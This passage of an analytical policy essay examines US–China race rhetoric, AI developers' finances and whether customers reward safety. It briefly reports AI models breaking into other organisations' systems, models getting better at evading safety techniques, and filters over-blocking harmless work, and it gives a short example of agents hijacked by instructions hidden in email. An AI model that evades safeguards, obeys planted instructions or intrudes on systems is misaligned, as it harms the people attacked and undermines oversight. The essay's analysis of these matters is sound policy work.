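In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

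Others cited the rivalry when they asked for tighter export controls. In written answers after a House hearing in June 2025, a witness reported that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power to match American ones (U.S. Congress, 2025). In December, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that Chinese labs were using distillation to stay "right on our heels" (Chhabra, 2025).

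In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them otherwise, given the value of the technology and the lack of any means of enforcement. In assurance-game terms, he put *p* close to zero.

Amodei changed his tone on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

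The change was only partial. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that the same essay argues democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. Under his own condition, he would therefore not get that much time unless China also slowed down or the gap grew.

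Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Two days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing had dismissed the plan. In November, Amodei (2026) again backed safety coordination with China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

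### Has the talk changed what anyone does?

The clearest effects are on American regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should minimise its rules because outrunning its adversary matters more than anything else. Trump acted on something like this view on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on vetting advanced AI systems hours before it was due. He said that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

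Twelve days later Trump issued a version of the order. It lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though Fortune could not tell at first how much the text had changed. The argument about China delayed the order by twelve days and may have weakened it, though Trump also gave jobs as a reason. The evidence from California is weaker. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, his stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

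Race talk also influenced the first sweeping export controls, in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI became a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. The research firm Rhodium Group sees a "snowball effect" since then, in which American controls and China's responses provoke each other. This makes the effect of race talk hard to isolate, because a Chinese official who expects the United States to race could have formed that expectation from the controls alone.

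A few signs suggest that talk of a race matters in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Transformer reports this from Samm Sacks, a researcher who was there. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies' models would advance anyway, and that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

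Liu's reasoning is what the assurance game predicts of a player with a low *p*, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing. He was also writing partly about his own career, and his view isn't universal. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technologists and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of calls to slow down but don't reject them outright. If that is right, *p* may be low on both sides but not too low for cooperation.

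Hostile descriptions could also make it harder to win public support at home for an agreement. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The letter concedes that the study covered the public and not the leaders who would negotiate.

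### If the race is real

The best reply is that the race exists whatever people call it and would continue if they stopped talking about it. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are months behind American ones. American companies would still compete with each other for customers if nobody mentioned China again. If their payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, more trusting language would change nothing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, accordingly thinks Trump's instinct about winning is right.

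A true warning is also valuable. In the assurance game, a company that is falsely reassured stays careful while its rival races, and gets 0 points instead of the 2 it would get by racing. After a false alarm, two companies that would have been careful both race, and each gets 2 points instead of 4. Either mistake leaves the company 2 points worse off, so a company that thinks only of itself has equal reason to fear both. But a false alarm is worse for others. The rival also loses 2 points, whereas false reassurance leaves it 1 point better off, and the public is exposed to two careless developers instead of one.

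This reply shows that talk is not the main cause of the competition, but talk could still do harm. A real rivalry can be an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it expected the others to. Exaggerating the race does the most damage in that kind of game.

### Telling a description from an excuse

One test of such talk is whether the rival turns out to be as close as people claimed. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. An American official who looked into Altman's Manhattan Project claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Wang's claim about spending is hard to reconcile with the United States' much larger share of new AI computing power.

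Chhabra's claim has held up better, though "right on our heels" was a slight exaggeration. In the UK institute's hacking tests, open-weight models were already less than a year behind in 2025, and the gap has narrowed since.

However, similar benchmark scores may not matter much. Bauschard asks what a lead would let one country do to the other, whether countermeasures could defeat it, and whether it would outlast the next model release. A Chinese model that scored two points higher for a month would be a poor reason to skip a safety test, much weaker than a lasting Chinese ability to disable American weapons.

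The Chinese government's aims also matter. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power for one huge project. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of investment. This evidence fits a government that wants a strong AI industry and guards its experts, but it is weak evidence of an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first.

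An argument is more suspect if its conclusion stays the same when the facts change. In January 2025 Sacks thought American companies needed fewer rules because China was close. In May 2026 Trump opposed a rule while claiming a "very substantial lead" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). A large lead ought to leave more time for testing. If neither a small lead nor a large one can justify a rule, the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

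Companies' arguments about the race also match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic argues that America wins by withholding chips from China, where its competitors would be stronger if they had more of them. Either company may be right, and both may be sincere, but calling the contest a race doesn't show which policy is better. Calls for restraint deserve the same suspicion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down.

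None of these tests shows whether race talk makes developers less careful. To find out, researchers would need to measure how likely developers think their rivals are to hold back, and whether developers cut testing when they think it less likely. Nobody has published such measurements. The only evidence that race talk has weakened trust between developers is a few remarks like Liu's, but its use in arguments against regulation is publicly documented.

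## Can the companies afford to be careful?

A developer that tests a model for an extra month still has to pay its staff and suppliers, so it needs savings or loans to cover any sales it loses. Suppose two companies each have bills of $1 billion a month, which their sales normally just cover, and a delay costs each of them a month's sales. The one with $20 billion in the bank still has $19 billion left, but the one with $0.5 billion goes bankrupt unless someone lends it money, even if the delay would have paid for itself within a year.

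A company close to failure also has less to lose from an accident. Imagine that releasing an untested model carries a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the company. A rich company is more likely to survive if it waits for the tests, but a company with a 40% chance of running out of money before they finish is more likely to survive if it skips them, even though its model is just as dangerous to everyone else.

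### Four measures of a company's finances

The AI industry can look rich or poor, depending on the measure. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly the chips and electricity that run its models. Operating profit also subtracts the cost of research, training new models and other staff. Cash in hand determines how long a company can keep making losses. Future commitments are what it has already promised to pay.

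Suppose a developer receives $10 billion from customers, spends $5 billion on serving them, and spends $8 billion on research and everything else. Its gross margin is 50%, but it has an operating loss of $3 billion. It could end that loss by doing less research, so slowing down would improve its finances, at least for a while. A developer that lost money on every request it served could not end its losses this way. A company that has promised to pay for chips for ten years also has fewer options, because it owes the money whether it uses the chips or not.

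### Anthropic

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of its $17 billion in revenue. A quarter earlier it had made an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main reasons Anthropic gave investors. It had used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

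Anthropic's underlying business makes money. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, excluding stock pay and donation charges. The company's gross margin is almost certainly higher because it doesn't count research costs. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into its shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

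Anthropic has spent very little of the money it has raised. As Mowshowitz reads the original October filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out, despite an operating loss of $693 million. A company can gain cash while making a loss because some costs, such as stock-based pay, don't use cash, and customers may pay in advance.

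Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had raised $91.6 billion in its share offering and another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, both before costs. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could now draw on roughly $264 billion. Its operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate, it could cover its operating costs for almost four years with no revenue.

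Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can afford this if its sales hold up, but its reserves alone would cover less than a third of the total.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which draws on investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The $10.9 billion includes some non-cash costs but leaves out $2.6 billion in stock pay.

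| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |
| Stock pay left out of the adjusted result | about $1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fundraising since then | $117.6 billion raised | up to $20 billion sought |

In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had expected, and it now wants no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Raising $20 billion would cover about five and a half months of adjusted losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI probably isn't close to running out of money, since in February it announced $110 billion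 of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. But unlike Anthropic, it has to keep persuading investors to pay for its losses.

The need for money may already have changed one of OpenAI's policies. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising there "unsettling" and a "last resort". By August OpenAI expected the adverts to bring in $1 billion a year, a small fraction of its revenue. The reversal suggests that a company making large losses may give up a restriction it placed on itself, although showing adverts is not a safety failure.

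### Why OpenAI delayed its share offering

On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would not offer shares to the public in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on working with governments, and was happy to do it as a private company. His argument is sensible because a listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its share price may fall if a safety delay hurts those results.

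OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay its public offering. In June, Bloomberg had reported that the company might wait until 2027 because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI might well have waited anyway, so the delay is weak evidence that it would give up money for safety.

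### Richer and poorer rivals

Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. In 2025 Alphabet made a net profit of about $130 billion and Meta about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Alphabet's average quarterly profit was about three times OpenAI's loss in the third quarter. Neither Alphabet nor Meta would go bankrupt if it held back a model for a year, though it could fall behind in AI. Both have chosen to spend heavily. Alphabet said in February that it expected to spend at least $175 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, more than its 2025 profit.

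Musk's xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the sale of extra shares brought the total to $85.7 billion. That gives xAI access to far more money than a start-up normally has, although SpaceX must also fund its rockets and satellites.

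The leading Chinese developers vary even more. Alibaba and ByteDance have large, profitable businesses outside AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each, while Anthropic raised about 200 times as much in November. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's net loss was about 12 times its revenue.

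Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. A shortage of money would help explain this, because a poor company can hardly pay for months of safety work that its customers may never notice. But users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so even a rich company might see little point in adding them.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, holds back a new model for a month of extra testing. In the mildest case, its customers only postpone their purchases. Even if they postpone a whole month's worth, the company gets its $5.7 billion a month late. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the wait costs it about $47 million, or 0.3% of the quarter's revenue. But the company needs enough cash to pay its bills in the meantime, and one without reserves could fail.

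The cost is far higher if customers leave for good. If 5% of them do, the company loses $3.4 billion of revenue a year. Assume that 40% of this would have been left after paying for the chips to serve those customers. The company then loses $1.36 billion of profit every year. With future profits discounted at 10% a year, the total loss is worth

$1.36 billion / 0.10 = $13.6 billion,

or almost 300 times as much as when sales are only postponed.

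A delay can still be worth this much if the tests prevent a ruinous accident. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion. A company worth that much should accept a $13.6 billion cost if the extra month lowers its chance of ruin by more than 0.9 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to other losses.

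| Effect of a month's delay | Cost to the company | Fall in the chance of ruin that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A month's sales postponed | $0.05 billion | 0.003 points |
| 1% of customers lost for good | $2.7 billion | 0.18 points |
| 5% of customers lost for good | $13.6 billion | 0.9 points |
| 10% of customers lost for good | $27.2 billion | 1.8 points |

The true cost for a leading developer is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, because its existing models stay on sale during the delay. At least half of the AI buyers in Ramp's payment data already use both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can move work to a rival for a month and then move it back. But a business that rebuilds its software around the rival's model may not return, and the developer can't know in advance how many customers will do that.

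Anthropic already absorbs competitive losses larger than the smallest figure in the table. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A delay might also save money. If Anthropic could do without a tenth of its short-term computing power for a month because of the delay, it would save about $170 million, more than the cost of postponed sales.

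### When chips are scarcer than money

A company with plenty of money can still be short of computing power. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity Anthropic has under contract from the capacity that is built, powered and running. Local opposition, slow construction or a late connection to the electricity grid can delay a data centre Anthropic has already signed a contract for. Anthropic then has to limit how much customers use its models, make new customers wait, or buy scarce capacity elsewhere at a higher price.

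The shortage means that a developer may have to cut other work to do more safety research. A hypothetical developer might use 60% of its chips to serve customers, 35% for capability research and 5% for safety research, the safety share that Gan assumes. If it wanted to double its safety research and could rent more chips, it could leave its other work unchanged. If it couldn't get more, it would have to take them from capability research, which would lose a seventh of its chips, or from customers, which would cut its capacity to serve them by a twelfth. For a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and no spare capacity, taking them from customers could mean giving up $1.4 billion in sales every quarter.

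The limit isn't absolute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in one quarter by paying a premium, and it could presumably buy some for safety research the same way. But safety researchers have to compete for those chips with teams that can use them to earn money immediately or build a better model. Having plenty of money doesn't remove that competition or shorten tests that need weeks of human work.

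### Commitments and expectations

Large commitments to suppliers make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic halved its research, it would still owe its suppliers the same amount. While chips are scarce, it could perhaps rent out the ones it no longer needed at a good price. But if every developer slowed down under a common rule, many would have spare chips at the same time and the rental price would fall. In this respect, a common rule could cost each company more than slowing down alone, though it would protect each one from losing customers to the others.

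Some spending commitments are easier to get out of than a signed lease. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that OpenAI could still revise much of its plan.

Investors' expectations are another source of pressure. OpenAI's fundraising trouble came soon after it reported lower revenue than it had led investors to expect, and a safety delay that slowed its growth could also disappoint them. The direct cost would be modest if investors were still willing to buy. Selling $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion would mean giving up 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%. The greater danger for a company with large losses is that investors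 might refuse to buy at any reasonable price.

Anthropic doesn't need new money soon, but it now has public shareholders. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe. A lower share price would make Anthropic's stock-based pay less attractive to staff whom its rivals want to hire. Most of the seven companies that bought shares privately sell chips or computing power, so they have another reason to want Anthropic to keep expanding.

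These investors can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. The private buyers' shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic's managers are therefore freer than most to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, though the structure doesn't require them to.

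Investors also received unusually blunt warnings before they bought their shares, so they can't claim to be surprised if extra safety rules later cost the company money. Anthropic told them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might make their alignment harder to measure. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that AI might "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. Rijo explains that crossing the threshold could trigger extra safety rules.

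Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own, and he thinks pacing measures other than embedded evaluators have to involve the whole industry. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The company has enough money to survive a long delay, so its reluctance must have another cause, most likely the fear of losing its place in the market while its rivals carry on.

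### How much goes to safety?

A company that can afford safety work may not pay for it. The developers have disclosed only scattered figures, none of which shows the full share of money, staff or computing power that goes to safety.

Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its evaluation partnership with Accenture. That is at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its charge for matching employees' donations in a single quarter was ten times that yearly amount. The partnership covers only one kind of safety work, so Anthropic's total spending on safety is certainly higher.

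OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of what it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if its supply has grown tenfold since, the promised amount would be 2% of what it has now.

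Information about staff is just as limited. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 people at the company were still working on AGI safety, down from about 30. OpenAI then had well over a thousand employees. The figure understates its total safety work, because other staff worked on preventing misuse and on making released models behave well.

Any such share also depends on what counts as safety. A company could double its reported safety budget just by relabelling work that also improves its products. A more useful figure would be its spending on safety work that brings in no extra sales, since competition threatens that spending most. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether safety spending has kept up with revenue, which grew twelvefold in a year at Anthropic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more money could even make the industry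 as a whole less careful if there are many rivals.

Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic could all survive a long delay, and xAI has a rich parent company, so thin margins do not explain their haste. The condition of thin margins holds partly for OpenAI, which depends on investors to cover its losses, and most clearly for Chinese start-ups such as Z.ai. The evidence is good for Anthropic, whose figures come from a securities filing, although its latest quarterly accounts are unaudited. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from press reports of investor documents, and the figures for Z.ai's losses are more than a year old. Even the richest developers are short of computing power and could lose customers if they slowed down alone.

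## Do customers reward safety?

A company that can afford safety precautions has more reason to take them if its customers will pay for them. In a race to the top, companies compete on safety because it is profitable. One company shows that a carefully built model sells, its rivals copy its precautions to win customers back, and the first company then has to improve again to keep its advantage.

Anthropic has argued for years that safety can be good for business. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) suggested that other developers would have a reason to invest in alignment research if it also made models more valuable. In September 2026 Amodei said the company aimed to show that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies would compete on safety. Claude Fable 5 had launched that June with new filters against misuse, and Puresource News quoted Dianne Penn,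 an Anthropic product manager, using the phrase "race to the top" about the launch.

Anthropic has succeeded commercially. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 19.5% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in January 2026, while 35.9% paid OpenAI. By April, Anthropic led by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. This shows that a company can spend money on safety and still win customers, but not that the safety work attracted them. Rivals who think customers chose Anthropic for other reasons have little reason to copy its safety work.

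### Safety for buyers and safety for strangers

Suppose a safeguard costs a buyer *k* in money and inconvenience, and prevents losses of *b* for that buyer and *t* for everyone else. A self-interested buyer wants the safeguard if *b* is greater than *k*, while society benefits if *b* + *t* is greater than *k*. When *k* falls between *b* and *b* + *t*, self-interested buyers reject a safeguard that would benefit society.

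A business that loses $100,000 a year to its AI model's mistakes would pay $20,000 more for a model that made half as many. But a filter that stops the model from helping with biological weapons saves the business almost nothing, because any one business is unlikely to be among an attacker's victims. If the filter also blocks harmless work worth $1,000 a year, the business would rather not have it. Across 100,000 such businesses, the filter would cost $100 million a year, and each would prefer a model without it even if the filter prevented $1 billion of expected harm to others.

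| Kind of safety | Whom it mainly protects | When buyers notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The buyer | In everyday use |
| Data protection | The buyer and its own customers | When they read the contract, or after a leak |
| Resistance to hijacking | The buyer, and anyone a hijacked agent might attack | In security tests, or after an attack |
| Filters against weapons and hacking | Strangers | When the filters block harmless work |
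| Containment during the developer's own tests | Strangers | Almost never |

Safety for customers and safety for other people overlap most in resistance to hijacking. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI agent that reads them may obey. A bank has an obvious reason to pay for an agent that won't send its money to a thief. Other people benefit too, since an attacker could use a hijacked agent against them.

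Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is convincing for behaviour that customers see. When users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT had started flattering them, Sam Altman said OpenAI was working on fixes "asap". But customers can't complain about a flaw that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations, which is where METR could not rule out misalignment.

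### What business buyers ask for

Surveys suggest that buyers worry mostly about their own losses. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that in a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and made-up answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. In another Futurum Group survey, on how organisations choose AI vendors, expertise mattered to 52% and price to 45%. The firm also reports a clear preference for vendors with strong security.

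Sellers may be slow to respond even to these worries. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), written for the research firm Gartner, reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee thinks this is a mistake, because good guardrails remove buyers' doubts and so sales close faster.

A few customers say that safety influenced them. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told VentureBeat that Anthropic had "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other developers. But a security company probably cares more about this than most buyers, and Patel may have been referring mainly to the protection of his company's code.

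Programming is a simpler explanation than safety for Anthropic's growth. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. When Ramp listed the main threats to Anthropic's new lead in the spring, it named outages, declining quality and the cost of Anthropic's models, but not dangerous AI.

### Sales after the Hugging Face break-in

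The break-in at Hugging Face was a natural test of whether buyers punish a developer for harming strangers. It became public in late July, so August was the first full month businesses had to react. The table shows the share of Ramp's business customers that paid each company. The figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (June), *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (July) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (August), and from Kharazian (October).

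| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share rose slightly after the break-in. If one in twenty of its business customers had left because of the break-in and nobody had replaced them, its share would have fallen by about two points. Anthropic's share rose more between June and October, but it had also been growing faster before the break-in, and its growth slowed in August.

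OpenAI's revenue was also up 35% in the quarter to date by August, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. Growth from the new model may have hidden the loss of some customers. Ramp's measure also counts a business as a customer if it pays anything, so it would miss one that moved half its work elsewhere. And Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems too, so a buyer looking for a developer with a clean record would not have found one there. The figures are still good evidence against a large exodus of customers.

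### When caution loses customers

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of safeguards that annoyed customers. Its filters could block questions that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic also kept all users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Forrester, which advises business buyers, treated this as a risk for them to consider.

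Even a good filter interrupts many harmless users for each dangerous one. Suppose one session in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter interrupts 4% of the harmless ones. It would then interrupt about 4,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one it catches. Anthropic said it knew the biology filter would frustrate legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also said that a later filter against hacking flagged harmless coding requests more often.

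Another safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing rival frontier models, and at first users couldn't see when it applied. After complaints, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The safeguard may have protected the public from careless developers, but customers had reason to be suspicious of it because it also protected Anthropic from competitors.

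In its first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic. Ramp blamed the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late August, Kharazian also blamed the strict data storage rules, Kitson reports. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in late July, and within weeks businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, had no compulsory data retention, and triggered its safety filters about 85% less often, according to West Virginia University (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as an answer to many of the complaints about Fable 5. Because Opus 5 changed both price and caution, their effects on spending are hard to separate.

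In September Anthropic relaxed the filters on its Fable series as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. In the example above, that would leave 600 interruptions for each dangerous request instead of 4,000. If the filters still catch the dangerous request, customer pressure has improved them. But if they now miss it, customers get fewer interruptions while other people face more risk. Sales would rise in both cases, so we can't tell from sales which one happened.

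Anthropic did give businesses part of what they wanted without giving up monitoring. It offered them privacy protection that it called equivalent to keeping no data, but that still let the company police malicious use. Competition for customers probably works best on problems like this one, where engineering can reduce the conflict between the buyer's interests and everyone else's.

Anthropic's costliest disagreement was with the Pentagon. *Two Anthropics* (2026) reports that the company would not relax its restrictions on military use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which led to a contracting dispute and a court fight. The contract was tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, but the company took the dispute seriously enough to list it among the risks it described to investors, as Nolan notes.

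Consumers seemed to approve of the refusal, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. This is the best evidence that some customers reward a company for protecting other people, since few of them can have expected an autonomous weapon to target them. But it only shows a brief reaction. Downloading the app is free, the dispute gave Anthropic a great deal of publicity, and many new users soon stop using Claude.

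### Do rivals copy safety practices?

Customer demand is only one of the things that could drive a race to the top. Supporters of the idea also expect researchers to prefer working for a careful company, and regulators to ask why its rivals can't take the same precautions. Rivals might therefore copy a safety practice even if it brings in no sales.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and Meta took 17 months to follow.

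| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |

The dates suggest that governments played a large part in the spread of safety frameworks. Google published its framework days before an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, Meta, xAI and other developers promised to publish theirs by the next one, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta and xAI did so that month. *Two Anthropics* argues more generally that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused them, because every company faced the same regulatory pressure. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, since governments could more easily ask for frameworks once one company had shown what they looked like.

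A company can also copy the form of a practice without much of its substance. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a model crossed one of Meta's danger thresholds only if it supplied every capability an attack required. A model that made only the hardest step of building a weapon easy would fall below the threshold.

But public criticism from rivals can push companies toward stronger safety practices. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said Anthropic's tests were too weak to rule out dangerous skill at AI research. Rivals have the expertise to spot such weaknesses and a commercial reason to point them out.

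The practice of embedding evaluators spread faster than frameworks did. Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and the company announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI announced its own agreements with four groups in mid-November, two months after Amodei's promise. But OpenAI also had an embarrassing break-in to answer for, and several states were suing it. Ramp's figures give no sign that it was losing business customers over safety, so customer pressure probably didn't persuade it.

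Much of the industry had at first responded differently to the break-in. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week of the news, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Better defences would help potential victims, but the agents would still need to be contained.

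### Does a race to the top need a legal minimum?

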